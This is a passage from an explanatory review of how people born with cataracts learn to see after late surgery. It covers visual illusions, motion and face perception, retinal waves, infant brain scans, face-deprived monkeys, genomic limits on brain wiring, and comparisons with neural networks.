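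Some evidence suggests that late-sighted people acquire a useful but incomplete link between sight and touch. Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, found that late-sighted people quickly learn to combine the two senses after surgery, and that within years some do so as well as is theoretically possible. But sight and touch are also linked automatically, without deliberate matching. When sighted people cross their hands, they tend to assign a touch to the wrong hand because they automatically place it in visual space. People blind from birth do not make this mistake. Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, tested people with a history of congenital or developmental cataracts on this task and concluded that the automatic link requires vision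 early in life.

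## Which visual abilities are present before any visual experience?

People who have just gained sight cannot match what they see to what they have felt, but they have some visual abilities from the start. The most surprising evidence is that, two days after surgery, newly sighted children misjudge the lengths of lines in much the same way as children who have always seen.

### Illusions two days after surgery

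In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins that spread outwards at its ends looks longer than an equal line whose fins fold back like arrowheads. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal bars lie across a pair of lines that converge towards the top, like railway tracks running into the distance, and the upper bar looks longer.

The psychologist Richard Gregory argued in the 1960s that such illusions come from learned perspective. An object's image on the retina shrinks with distance, so the visual system has to allow for distance when it judges size. A line that covers two degrees of the visual field is about 3.5 centimetres long at one metre and 7 centimetres long at two metres. Converging lines usually belong to a receding surface, so the upper Ponzo bar seems farther away and therefore longer. Outward fins resemble the far corner of a room, and folded fins resemble the near corner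 of a building. On this account, people learn what these patterns mean by living among rooms and roads, and then misapply what they learned to flat drawings.

Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues tested this in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset* (2015) with children aged 8 to 16 from Project Prakash. There were nine children, according to The Panda's Thumb's *We may be more hardwired than we thought* (2015). All were born with dense cataracts in both eyes, and before surgery they could see only hand movements close to their faces, according to Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind*. Forty-eight hours after surgery, the experimenters showed them versions of both figures and asked whether the two lines were equal and, if not, which was longer. The children saw both illusions, as did sighted children of similar age and social background. Nine children are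 too few to show that the illusions were equally strong in the two groups, but a child who did not see an illusion would have had no reason to keep choosing the line that looks longer to everyone else.

This is evidence against the learned-perspective account, because the children had had only two days to learn what converging lines mean. They probably could not see depth in drawings at all, since other late-sighted patients saw the faces of a drawn cube as separate objects. If so, the Müller-Lyer illusion is unlikely to depend on seeing the figure as a corner. Two boys with cataracts from birth, studied by Maimon and colleagues, also saw both illusions within days of surgery.

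Andres, McKyton and colleagues (2017), in *Size constancy following long-term visual deprivation*, object that such children may not have been as blind as their diagnosis suggests. They tested 23 Ethiopian children on size constancy, the ability to judge an object's real size whatever its distance. Most did reasonably well, and they tended to overestimate the size of far objects, whereas sighted children typically underestimate it. Doctors had diagnosed full cataracts in both eyes, but closer examination showed that the children had had some sight before surgery, usually at very close range. Andres and colleagues think Gandhi's children may have learned from similarly limited vision. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the children had never seen anything, but it explains the illusions less well, since a child who can see only a few centimetres away gets little practice with roads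 and the far corners of rooms.

Gregory had his own evidence from S.B., who regained his sight at 52. *Recovery from Early Blindness* describes a test in which S.B. adjusted one Müller-Lyer figure until it looked as long as another, which measured 74 centimetres. His four settings were off by 10, 16.5, 17 and 16 centimetres, or about 15 on average, compared with 20 for ten people with normal sight. So he saw the illusion, though less strongly than average, and some people with normal sight see it no more strongly than he did. This does little to support the idea that experience creates the illusion.

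If the children did not learn the illusions, there are two main possible explanations. Natural selection could have built the association between converging lines and depth into the brain, since converging lines have signalled depth for as long as animals have had eyes. Or the illusions could be side effects of simple processing in the eye and the first stages of the brain, and have nothing to do with depth.

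*Mechanisms underlying simultaneous brightness contrast* (Sinha, Crucilla and colleagues, 2020) makes a good case that simple processing produces a different illusion, in which a grey disc looks lighter on a dark background than an identical disc does on a light one. A traditional explanation is that the viewer takes the dark area for a shadow and infers that the disc in it must be pale. In one experiment, the researchers placed two identical patches on a strip that was darker at one end but looked uniform because of its surroundings. The patches still looked different, although viewers could see no shadow to reason about. In another experiment, the two eyes saw strips shaded in opposite directions, which together looked uniform. How bright the patches looked depended on which eye received them, although viewers could not tell which eye that was. The brain must therefore work out brightness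 before it combines the signals from the two eyes, which is too early for knowledge of shadows to play a part. Newly sighted children also saw this illusion immediately.

Nobody has located the source of the Müller-Lyer illusion as precisely, but blur could produce some of it. A visual system that averages over small areas will merge each fin with the end of its line, which shifts the apparent end outwards or inwards. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that children with poor sight from birth see the illusion more strongly than other children, and that it weakens with age. This is what one would expect if blur contributed to the illusion, and the opposite of what one would expect if people needed years of looking to acquire it. Blur cannot fully explain the illusion, though, because people also experience it by touch when they trace a raised version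 with a finger.

Some simple visual abilities are absent at first sight. Psychologists long thought that people are born able to group things, for instance by seeing a grid of light and dark squares as rows when each row has its own shade. In *Gestalt processing in late-sighted children and deep neural networks*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) asked ten late-sighted children whether such grids ran across or down. The children did poorly before surgery and no better a month afterwards, and five of them were still doing poorly after about four months. Sighted babies can group by shade at three months. Newly sighted children can therefore be fooled by a figure with converging lines but unable to tell whether a grid runs across or down.

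### Recognising movement from a few dots

If an experimenter films someone walking in the dark with small lights on their joints, a single frame looks like scattered dots, but a viewer sees a walking person as soon as the lights start to move. Psychologists call this the perception of biological motion.

Newborns have at least the beginnings of the ability to perceive biological motion. *Anomalous Perception of Biological Motion in Autism*, a review, describes an experiment in which two-day-old babies preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to the same dots moving at random or to the hen upside down. The experimenters used a hen because the babies would not have seen one before. The babies may have responded only to something that most walking creatures share, without recognising an animal in the dots.

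Bottari (2015), in *The neural development of the biological motion processing system*, tested 12 people who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes and had surgery at ages from a few months to several years. The participants could pick out a walking figure among distracting dots as well as matched controls. An early wave in the brain's electrical response also differed between the walker and scrambled dots, as it did in controls.

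Identifying what someone is doing is harder than detecting a walker. In *Biological Action Identification Does Not Require Early Visual Input for Development*, Rajendran, Bottari and colleagues (2020) showed 12 such patients animated stick figures performing ten actions, such as kicking, lifting and climbing stairs, each from three angles. The patients knew the list of actions in advance, so guessing would have given about 10% correct, but they averaged 85%. Sighted people averaged 95% with clear vision, but when they wore filters that blurred their sight to match the patients', the two groups no longer differed reliably.

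The same patients then watched a cloud of dots in which some drifted left or right while the others moved at random, and had to report the direction of the drift. They did worse than sighted people, even when the sighted people wore the filters. This comparison rules out the explanations that the patients were good at every motion task or that the stick figures were the only thing large enough for them to see. Early vision matters for judging the overall direction of the dots, but apparently much less for recognising actions such as a kick.

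However, these patients were not newly sighted. Rajendran and colleagues tested them an average of ten years after surgery, and four of the 12 had had surgery before they were six months old. One man had surgery at 18 and took the test six months later, which still gave him plenty of time to watch people move. The results therefore show that people who miss early vision can later recognise human actions, but not that they can do so on the first day after surgery. Blind children also know a great deal about kicking and climbing from their own bodies, which may help them interpret the figures once they can see.

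The ability to see people in moving dots is also not entirely normal. In *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience*, Naveh, Attias and colleagues (2025) asked 23 late-sighted Ethiopian children whether a figure made of dots was walking to the left or right of straight ahead. On average, the children needed the path to be 8.9 degrees off straight ahead to tell, while sighted controls who watched blurred videos needed 4.3. When the dots showed two people meeting, 17 of 24 late-sighted children could not reliably tell a friendly encounter from an aggressive one. The basic ability seems to survive years of blindness, but without the fine discriminations that make it socially useful.

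### Training before the eyes open

Behaviour alone can't show what prior structure produces these abilities, so researchers have to examine the brains of animals that have not yet seen anything.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1963 on kittens that had never seen a pattern, the youngest about eight days old. In an adult cat, a typical cell in the first visual area of the cortex fires when an edge at a particular angle crosses a particular part of the retina, and stops firing if the edge turns too far. Hubel and Wiesel found that many cells in the inexperienced kittens already responded best to edges at certain angles, though sluggishly. Later researchers disputed how many of these cells were as selective as an adult's. Maimon and colleagues note that Hubel and Wiesel believed a basic organisation exists at birth but that normal development needs visual input.

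Newborn macaques also have maps of the visual field throughout the visual system, including in areas that will later respond to objects, according to *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017).

Genes alone may not produce all of this wiring, because the retina is active long before light can reach it. In 1991 Markus Meister, Rachel Wong, Denis Baylor and Carla Shatz recorded from up to 100 cells at once in the retinas of newborn ferrets and fetal cats. Neighbouring cells fired in bursts of a few seconds, followed by a minute or two of silence. These bursts, called retinal waves, swept across the retina at about a tenth of a millimetre per second.

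Such waves can wire up a brain because retinal cells that are farther apart start firing farther apart in time. Chemical signals first guide each nerve fibre from the retina to roughly the right part of the brain, where it branches and makes contact with many cells, including unsuitable ones. When a wave then crosses the retina, two cells 0.05 millimetres apart start to fire half a second apart, so their bursts overlap. If the cells are 2 millimetres apart, they start 20 seconds apart, and the first stops firing before the second begins.

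Neighbouring retinal cells that fire together drive a shared target cell in the brain harder than a distant retinal cell firing alone, so the brain cell tends to fire when they do. Connections that are active when the brain cell fires grow stronger, while silent ones weaken and eventually withdraw. Waves occur every minute or two, so this happens around a thousand times a day. The brain cell ends up receiving input from a small cluster of neighbours, and the rough map becomes precise. Waves also start independently in the two eyes, so cells in the left eye rarely fire in step with cells in the right, and the same process sorts the inputs from the two eyes into separate layers. In mice with a mutation that disrupts the waves, the maps stay blurred.

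This is training in almost the same sense as in a deep neural network. The waves are the examples and the strengthening of active connections is the learning rule, but the body generates the examples and nobody labels them. The waves are useful examples because neighbouring points in them tend to change together, as they do in real images, where neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. The front of a wave is also a moving edge. In 2008 Mark Albert and colleagues showed in simulations that a learner trained on wave-like patterns develops detectors for edges at particular angles, much like those in the kittens.

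So an ability can exist before any visual experience and still be learned, which blurs the usual contrast between what is innate and what comes from data. A child with cataracts presumably had retinal waves before birth like anyone else, so her brain had already learned from them by her first day of sight. A brain can learn from these waves which points are neighbours, and perhaps what an edge is, but nothing about particular objects such as cats or chairs.

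### Categories in babies and in people born blind

In adults, areas of the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, respond differently to different kinds of things. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in babies by scanning them while they were awake. They obtained usable scans from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. The babies saw 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The adults saw a larger set that included these 36.

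For each picture, the researchers recorded the pattern of activity across a region, then calculated how similar the patterns were for every pair of pictures. If two different cats produce more similar patterns than a cat and a tree do, the region's activity carries information about the category. The cats' patterns might also be similar because the cats look alike, so the researchers corrected for size, colour, elongation and compactness.

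Category patterns were present in the babies' brain activity at two months. The activity even separated animals from inanimate things, though only weakly. Its correlation with a perfect division between them was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. A region on the side of the brain that helps adults recognise objects showed no reliable pattern in the two-month-olds. This was unexpected because that region comes earlier in the usual chain of processing from simple features to whole categories, yet the later stage had apparently developed first.

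O'Doherty and colleagues then put the same pictures through AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognising images. They compared how similar its responses to different pictures were with how similar the brain's responses were. They used an untrained version with random connection strengths, one trained on labelled pictures and one trained without labels. The trained versions matched the babies' brains better than the untrained one. The features in a two-month-old's visual cortex are therefore of a kind that a learner can get from pictures alone.

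The babies may not have learned these features, since a brain that evolved to have them would match the trained network equally well. O'Doherty and colleagues suspect that some of the structure is innate, because two-month-olds see so poorly. But by the average age in the study, a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has spent nearly 600 hours looking at things. The correction also covered only four visual properties, so the babies' cortex may have been responding to others that differ between animals and furniture, such as texture or curved outlines. Researchers would have to scan newborns to separate learning from inheritance.

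People born blind have had no visual input, so they provide a different test. N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) studied the fusiform face area, a patch of ventral cortex that responds more to faces than to other things. According to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*, 15 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people felt 3D-printed faces and other objects while lying in a scanner. Touching faces produced similar activity in both groups. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior author, told MIT News that vision probably plays a role in sighted people, but that it is "not necessary to develop this particular patch".

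Researchers have found much the same with sound. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex does not require visual experience* (2017) reports that when 14 people born blind listened to noises connected with faces, bodies, scenes and objects, their ventral cortex responded by category. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023), Plaza, Renier and colleagues taught blind people to recognise simple faces that a device had turned into sounds, and these sounds activated the face area on the left side of the brain.

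These people had never seen a face, but they had touched faces and heard voices all their lives. The results show that a patch of cortex can come to specialise in faces without vision, but not whether it could do so without any experience of faces. The patch's position in the network may be innate. O'Doherty and colleagues note that the long-range connections of the future category areas exist from early infancy. If a patch is connected from the start to regions that process information about other people, it could come to specialise in faces through whichever sense provides information about them. Vision still seems to affect the outcome. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses*, which compares blind and sighted adults, argues that seeing helps to keep face and language responses separate in this part of the cortex.

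### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Arcaro and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see faces, an experiment that could not be done on people. The researchers wore welders' masks while raising the monkeys by hand, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The three had toys, furry surrogates to cling to and several play sessions a day, so they were deprived of little besides the sight of faces. The researchers later scanned them along with four macaques that had grown up seeing faces.

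The four controls had face patches, areas that responded more to faces than to objects, in the usual places. The three deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent responses to faces, or none. Their body areas, scene areas and maps of the visual field were normal, and their hand areas were larger than the controls', at 311 voxels (small units of brain volume) compared with 202 on average. Because the deficit was so specific, a generally poor upbringing can't explain it. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the deprived monkeys' face areas never reached normal strength, even after the animals had lived with other monkeys.

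Arcaro and colleagues explain how face patches could depend on seeing faces and still end up in the same place in every normal monkey. Monkeys are born with a map of the visual field in the cortex, where some strips receive input from the centre of gaze and others from the edges of the visual field. Young monkeys look straight at faces well before their face patches emerge at around five or six months, so faces repeatedly activate the same strips, and the connections there adjust to them. Scenes fill the whole view, and the scene areas develop where the map represents the edges of the visual field. On this account, the monkey needs a map, a learning rule and a habit of looking at faces, but no innate template of a face.

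Studies disagree about whether monkeys have an inborn preference for looking at faces. The face-deprived monkeys did not look at faces more than at other things, and Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to do so because faces matter in their lives. But *Face processing in animal models*, a review, describes Japanese macaques that still preferred faces after several months without seeing any, and three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces that seemed to have a rough idea of them. An inborn preference could fade without use, which would explain why the deprived monkeys lacked one later. Arcaro and colleagues allow for a similar loss in the cortex when they say that experience is necessary for the formation "or maintenance" of face areas. They scanned three animals months after birth, so they could not tell whether a face patch had never formed or had formed and then been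 lost.

A neural network deprived of faces did better than the monkeys. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes training AlexNet after removing every picture that contained a face. The network could still tell faces apart with no significant loss in performance, and some of its units responded selectively to faces, though less exclusively than in a network trained with faces. Features learned from other objects were apparently enough to pick out faces. The monkeys had also seen plenty of other objects, so either their brains reuse features less freely than the network did, or a patch large enough to appear in a scan requires more than a few selective units.

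The findings on blind people and on monkeys conflict less than they seem to. The blind people had felt faces and talked with other people, while the monkeys had never seen a face and probably had little reason to explore one by hand. Both results are compatible with the cortex having a region suited to faces that needs some experience of them to take on that role.

### How much could a genome specify?

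The genome's limited size is an independent reason to expect this kind of arrangement. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals function so well soon after birth because evolution has encoded much of their brain wiring in the genome. But the genome is small, so it can pass on only a limited amount of information about the brain, a constraint Zador calls a genomic bottleneck.

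In a simple animal, the genome has room for a complete list of the connections between nerve cells. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, the junctions through which one cell signals to another. Identifying one of 302 cells takes nine bits, which can distinguish 512 things, so listing the two cells at every synapse would take 7,000 × 18 bits, or about 16 kilobytes. The worm's genome has roughly 100 million letters at two bits each, or 25 megabytes, more than a thousand times the space required. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

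The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* gives 10¹⁴ bits as a common estimate of the brain's capacity, assuming that each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses stores one bit. That is 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

Even this figure is far too low for a wiring list, because one bit can record whether a connection is strong or weak but not where it leads. Identifying one cell among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. Listing only each synapse's destination would therefore take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes, which is 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Much of the genome also has no known function, and it has to encode the rest of the body as well.

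*Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. This doesn't quite follow, because a short rule can produce a very large structure if the structure is regular. For example, the rule "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" is the same length however many cells there are. The bottleneck limits how much arbitrary detail people can inherit, but not the size of the structure a rule can build.

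Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this in artificial networks. They used a small network as the genome. It took the labels of any two units in a much larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The small network could be hundreds of times smaller than the large one. Before any training of its own, the large network sometimes performed nearly as well as a fully trained one. A heavily compressed description can therefore encode useful abilities, at least for tasks like recognising simple images.

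The bottleneck doesn't rule out inborn knowledge of particular things either. A crude picture of a face, 32 pixels by 32 with eight bits per pixel, takes up one kilobyte, or about a millionth of the genome's capacity. The genome has room for a face template, a preference for things that move like animals and many other specifics, but not for a separate instruction for each synapse in the visual cortex. Most of what people inherit about vision must therefore be rules that apply to huge numbers of cells at once. For example, chemical gradients lay out a rough map, and a learning rule sharpens it, first using retinal waves and later using visual input.

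## What do late-sighted people learn to see, and how quickly?

If people inherit mainly rules for learning to see, a child who gains sight at ten should still be able to learn a good deal, provided the rules still work at that age. Late-sighted people do learn more than doctors once expected, though some abilities come much faster than others. According to Rawat's *When the blind gain sight, the brain rewires*, doctors for a long time rarely operated on older children or adults with congenital cataracts, because they expected these patients to adapt badly and thought the surgery was not worth the risk.

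| Ability | People tested | Soon after surgery | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing fine detail | 53 | Better for most | Average of 1.32 logMAR, compared with a poorer 2.19 before surgery |
| Seeing faint contrast | 11 | Varied widely | Five improved over six months |
| Joining the parts of an object in a still picture | 3 | Poor, unless the parts moved | Better after 10 to 18 months |
| Telling faces from other things | 5 | Absent | Much better within months |
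| Remembering pictures | 12 | No gain after a week | Close to sighted children with blurred vision after a year |
| Noticing which signals go together | 12, then 15 others | No clear gain in a month | 77.7% correct after three or more years |

### Detail and contrast

Suma Ganesh and colleagues (2014) operated on 53 Indian children over the age of eight who had had dense cataracts in both eyes since early infancy. Before surgery they could count fingers at best, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, and more than 90% of them saw better afterwards. Their average acuity for distant objects improved from 2.19 to 1.32 logMAR.

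The children's acuity improved from about 20/3100 to about 20/420. The bottom number of each fraction is 20 times 10 raised to the power of the logMAR score. *Visual Outcomes in Delayed Ophthalmic Procedures After Early and Prolonged Childhood Blindness* gives 20/2000 and 20/250 for the same two scores, which makes the children's sight look better than it was. By the end, they could see detail about seven times finer than at the start, but still 21 times coarser than normal. Letters on an eye chart are five times as tall as their gaps, so a child with 20/420 acuity can read letters about 12 millimetres tall from 40 centimetres away.

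Much of this gain may involve no learning, because removing a cloudy lens lets in detail at once. But most of the children kept improving between six weeks and six months after surgery, and the older ones improved about as much as the younger ones. Adults may need longer. Historical patients treated at 17 or later who had detailed records made most of their progress within a year to a year and a half, but only four had records covering a full year.

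Contrast sensitivity is the ability to see small differences between light and dark. People need it to see things like a grey kerb beside a grey road, which are much fainter than the black letters on a white eye chart. Kalia, Lesmes and colleagues measured it in 11 Prakash patients in *Development of pattern vision following early and extended blindness* (2014). The patients spent about five minutes identifying symbols on a tablet as the symbols became finer or fainter. They first took the test between one week and 26 months after surgery, and repeated it six months later.

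Five patients improved, five stayed about the same, and one got worse, probably because the membrane behind the new lens had clouded over. Two of those who improved could see contrasts about 30 times fainter than before. One of them needed a 50% difference between light and dark in the first test and less than 1% in the second.

Two of the Prakash patients improved in contrast sensitivity faster than babies do. Kalia and colleagues did not expect this, because contrast sensitivity stops improving at about age seven in sighted children, and M.M., who regained his sight at 43, showed no improvement in two years.

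Some of the change could have come from the eye recovering after surgery. To check, the researchers tested three patients before surgery and every week for three weeks afterwards. All three improved during those weeks, as they would if the optics were clearing, but one kept improving for months, which suggests a change in the brain. Practice with the test is an unlikely explanation, because each session had only 30 trials and adults with amblyopia often need thousands of trials to improve through training.

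Age at surgery did not predict who improved. A result from 11 patients is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what Ganesh and colleagues found for acuity in a group almost five times as large.

### From fragments to objects

Someone who can see the patches of colour in a scene still has to work out which of them belong together. Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues studied this in three people born blind, in *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (2009). The patients took each face of a drawn cube for a separate object.

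One of them, S.K., had cataracts that had dissolved without surgery and left his eyes with no lenses, so he needed only strong glasses. They improved his acuity from 20/900 to 20/120. Two weeks later he could distinguish colours, levels of brightness and directions of movement almost normally. He could also count shapes on a page, but had trouble if they overlapped. One would expect this if he counted each enclosed region as a separate object, since two overlapping circles form three regions.

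In *Learning to see*, Ostrovsky (2010) reports that when S.K. looked at a picture of a cow in a pasture, he pointed to the black and white patches on the cow, and to a few dark shadows, as separate objects. He did not break up the grass and sky in the same way. He had more difficulty joining the cow's patches into one object than separating the cow from the field.

Sighted people use cues in the picture to put such pieces together. If a branch disappears behind a post and another piece emerges in line with it on the far side, we see one branch. We also use the junctions where edges meet. The edge of the branch forms a T where it stops at the edge of the post, and we use this T to see that the post is in front.

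These cues helped the three patients very little. But when the parts of an object moved together, the patients saw them as one object. After 10 to 18 months of visual experience, they also did much better with still pictures, though they did not improve steadily. S.K. made little progress between six and twelve months after getting his glasses, but did better at 18 months.

Babies, like late-sighted people, learn to see moving objects as wholes before still ones. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a box. If the two visible ends moved together, the babies later looked longer at two short rods than at one long rod, which suggests that they had seen a single rod and found the two short ones new. Later experiments found the same in two-month-olds. When the rod stays still, babies do not see it as a single rod until about six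 and a half months.

### How movement could teach a brain to read still pictures

Ostrovsky thinks the patients learned to interpret still pictures by watching things move. He proposes that the brain starts with a single cue, that parts which move together belong together. It either inherits this cue or learns it very quickly.

When a cow walks past, her patches and outline move together, so the brain can treat them as one object without knowing what a cow is. It can then register how the parts of that object look, for instance that their edges line up, and how the boundary looks between objects that move separately. After many such examples, the viewer can predict from appearance alone which parts would move together, even in a photograph.

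In the language of machine learning, movement supplies the labels. Nobody has to tell the child which patches make up the cow.

Some cues would be very hard to learn without motion. A static picture of a branch partly hidden behind a post contains T-junctions, but it doesn't show which object the surface beside a junction belongs to. When wind moves the branch, its two visible pieces sway together while the post stays in place. Ostrovsky acknowledges that motion is less essential for learning that edges continue in a line. In simulations, a program learns this more easily from moving scenes, but static scenes also contain some information about it.

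The evidence for his account is indirect. The patients acquired the cues in the order he predicts, but they were also handling objects during those months, and they may have learned by touch that a cup, its handle and its painted flowers are one object even when they look like three. He also mentions a child with poor motion vision who saw a staircase as a confusing collection of lines, though he calls this case largely anecdotal. Raising animals in a world where nothing moves, as he suggests, would be a much better test.

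Ostrovsky also argues that the cues cannot just mature without learning. If they did, the patients should have had them as soon as they could see or, if a critical period had passed, never have acquired them. A nativist could reply that the cues do mature in most people and that these patients acquired them another way. Ostrovsky considers it wasteful for evolution to build in something that people can learn so well. This is not a strong reply, since evolution seems to have done that in chicks, which hatch with a link between touch and sight that newly sighted children acquire within about a week.

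The patients had handled solid objects all their lives and knew that a box is a single thing, yet they still saw its sides as separate objects. Their knowledge from touch did not help them see which parts of a picture belonged to the same object.

### Shapes that stay out of reach

In *The Limits of Shape Recognition following Late Emergence from Blindness*, McKyton, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2015) tested which cues to shape people can learn late by asking newly sighted people to find the odd item in an array. They could soon do this when the item differed in colour, size or shape. Sensitivity to colour develops especially quickly, and *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that it is normal within days of surgery.

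The same people generally failed when they had to infer something that a picture only implied, and they improved little at this in their first year of sight. They had trouble with shading, for example. A disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump to most of us because we assume that light comes from above, and it looks like a dent if we turn the picture upside down. They also had trouble with occlusion, where one shape partly hides another, and with illusory contours, such as the white triangle with no outline that we see when a few black discs have notches cut into them.

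This seems to conflict with the progress Ostrovsky's patients made with still pictures. A year may have been too short, as it nearly was for S.K. Or Ostrovsky's patients may have learned what many familiar things look like, which would let them see a cow as one animal without understanding T-junctions. That knowledge would not help with an array of simple shapes.

One woman's history suggests that late-sighted people can learn to see much more if they have decades. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* (2006) describes S.R.D., who was blind until she had surgery at 12 and was tested 20 years later. Her acuity was still poor, but she was proficient at tasks that required interpreting shapes and objects. She is only one person, and because nobody tested her in her first years of seeing, we don't know when she acquired these skills.

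Late-sighted children can learn at least one demanding kind of inference sooner than that. When a shape passes behind a narrow slit, the viewer sees only a sliver at a time and has to combine the slivers to perceive the whole. Orlov, Raveh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to perceive shape from temporal integration following late emergence from blindness*, found that Ethiopian children learned to do this with time and practice. Here too, the children were learning about shape from something that moved. The experiment's data set, Orlov's *Shape temporal integration following late emergence from blindness*, covers 23 patients aged 8 to 19.

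### Recognising that something is a face

Tapan Gandhi and colleagues reported in 2017 on five people who had gained sight late in childhood. The five were asked to pick out the faces from pictures ranging from real faces to things that only vaguely resembled one. They could not do this immediately after gaining sight, but improved markedly over the following months. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a 2022 review by May and colleagues, lists telling faces from non-faces among the abilities that withstand early blindness. That fits the eventual outcome, but the five had to learn the skill after surgery.

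They also had to learn where to look. Sharon Gilad-Gutnick, who worked with the Prakash children, told Rawat that most of them did not look at the face of the person speaking to them. They usually could if asked, but they mostly watched the hands. They generally started looking at faces after a few months. Hands move a great deal in conversation, and these children can interpret movement early.

Late-sighted children may learn about faces slowly partly because they watch hands instead. Arcaro and colleagues suggested that young monkeys develop face areas because they spend so much time looking straight at faces. A child who watches hands gets far fewer examples of faces, however many people are in the room. She has to identify people in other ways. One boy photographed a bottle of hand sanitiser and said it was his friend, apparently because the bottle and his friend's shirt were both blue.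 Even children who become good at spotting faces may have trouble telling them apart.

### Remembering pictures

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Development of Visual Memory Capacity Following Early-Onset and Extended Blindness*, followed 12 Prakash patients aged 8 to 22 for a year. Each patient studied a set of 10, 20 or 40 pictures, for six seconds per picture. The sets were either photographs of real scenes or abstract paintings. Five minutes later, the experimenters mixed the pictures with the same number of new ones and asked the patient which ones they had seen before.

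The patients remembered no more a week after their first operation than before it. They improved steadily over the following months, and a year after surgery they did about as well as 12 sighted schoolchildren wearing goggles that blurred their vision to a similar degree. The late-sighted group still scored slightly lower, and a comparison of groups this small could easily miss a modest difference. Like the sighted children, the patients remembered photographs better than paintings.

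The patients' acuity also improved during the year, which may partly explain why they remembered more. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the early months most of them saw at least as sharply as the schoolchildren with the strongest blur, yet remembered less.

Gupta and colleagues suspect that the patients learned to describe pictures to themselves in richer terms, and that their store of memories did not grow. A landscape seen as a tree beside a gate is easier to tell from others than one seen as a green blur above a brown one. To test whether training could have this effect, the researchers trained the neural network AlexNet on photographs of objects, stopping at several points to show it 100 new photographs. As training went on, the later layers' responses to different pictures became more distinct, while the first layer changed little. This shows that the explanation could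 work, but not that it is what happened in the children.

### Noticing what goes together

Ostrovsky's account requires the brain to notice when two things keep happening together. Gupta, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this ability directly in *The Role of Early Visual Experience in Cross‐Signal Dependency Detection*. For 20 seconds, two discs and a ring surrounding them flashed on a screen, and the viewer had to say which disc flashed more in step with the ring. In half the experiment, beeps replaced the ring.

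The 20 seconds contained 50 moments, and the ring and both discs were each on for 20 of them. Two unrelated signals that are each on 40% of the time should coincide 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), or 8 of the 50 moments. One disc coincided with the ring exactly 8 times. The other did so more often, from 10 times in the hardest trials to all 20 in the easiest. A single flash can't show which disc coincides with the ring more often, so the viewer has to gather evidence over many flashes.

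The researchers followed 12 children, averaging about ten years old, from before surgery until a month after it. The children scored a little better than guessing even before surgery, since the discs were large and bright enough for them to see. They showed no clear improvement over the month.

A separate group of 15 patients, who had surgery at least three years earlier, averaged 77.7% correct, compared with 86.6% for sighted people. The patients did about as well with beeps as with the ring, and they did better than the 12 children had done a month after surgery (p ≈ 0.03).

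The results for the 15 show that someone can miss at least eight years of clear vision and still do this task fairly well. Because the comparison is between different people, and nobody tested the 15 soon after their own surgery, we can't conclude that any of them had improved or that the ability develops over years of seeing.

The 15 were also 17.5 years old on average, and a teenager may do better than a ten-year-old at any task that requires 20 seconds of attention. Comparing them with the sighted group doesn't rule this out, because that group's average age was almost 19. Testing sighted ten-year-olds would have helped, because age would be the obvious explanation if they had scored no better than the newly sighted children. Patients who are still in touch with a research project after three years may also be the ones whose surgery went well.

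Poor acuity at the time of testing does not seem to matter much, since sighted adults scored 77% with heavily blurred vision and 76% without. Earlier surgery does not explain the older group's advantage, because that group had surgery later, at an average age of 12. The best way to find out what does explain it would be to test the same 12 children again in a few years.

### What the speed of learning implies

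The fastest gains suggest that these children already had most of what they needed, because a child who can match touch to sight within about a week has not built a visual system from nothing in that time. The two patients whose contrast sensitivity improved faster than a baby's had the advantage of more mature eyes, since much of the retina matures even if a child cannot see patterns.

The structure that made this possible need not be inborn, since retinal waves, touch and language could all have shaped it before surgery. Gupta and colleagues think that the little their patients saw through their cataracts may also have helped preserve the brain's machinery for visual memory. Senna and colleagues found that the ability to combine sight and touch also depends on experience after surgery, so the prior structure is not enough by itself.

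Skills that take months to learn are weaker evidence of prior structure. A year of seeing is about 5,000 waking hours, and with that much exposure, a learner with much less built in might also go from seeing fragments to seeing whole objects.

The unevenness of the results is the strongest evidence against a general-purpose learner. People who quickly learned to pick out an odd shape by its colour or outline made little progress with shading in a year. A lack of examples probably does not explain this, since almost every solid object in daylight has a lighter and a darker side. Either people are better prepared to learn some regularities than others, or these patients had lost some of their readiness to learn while they were blind.

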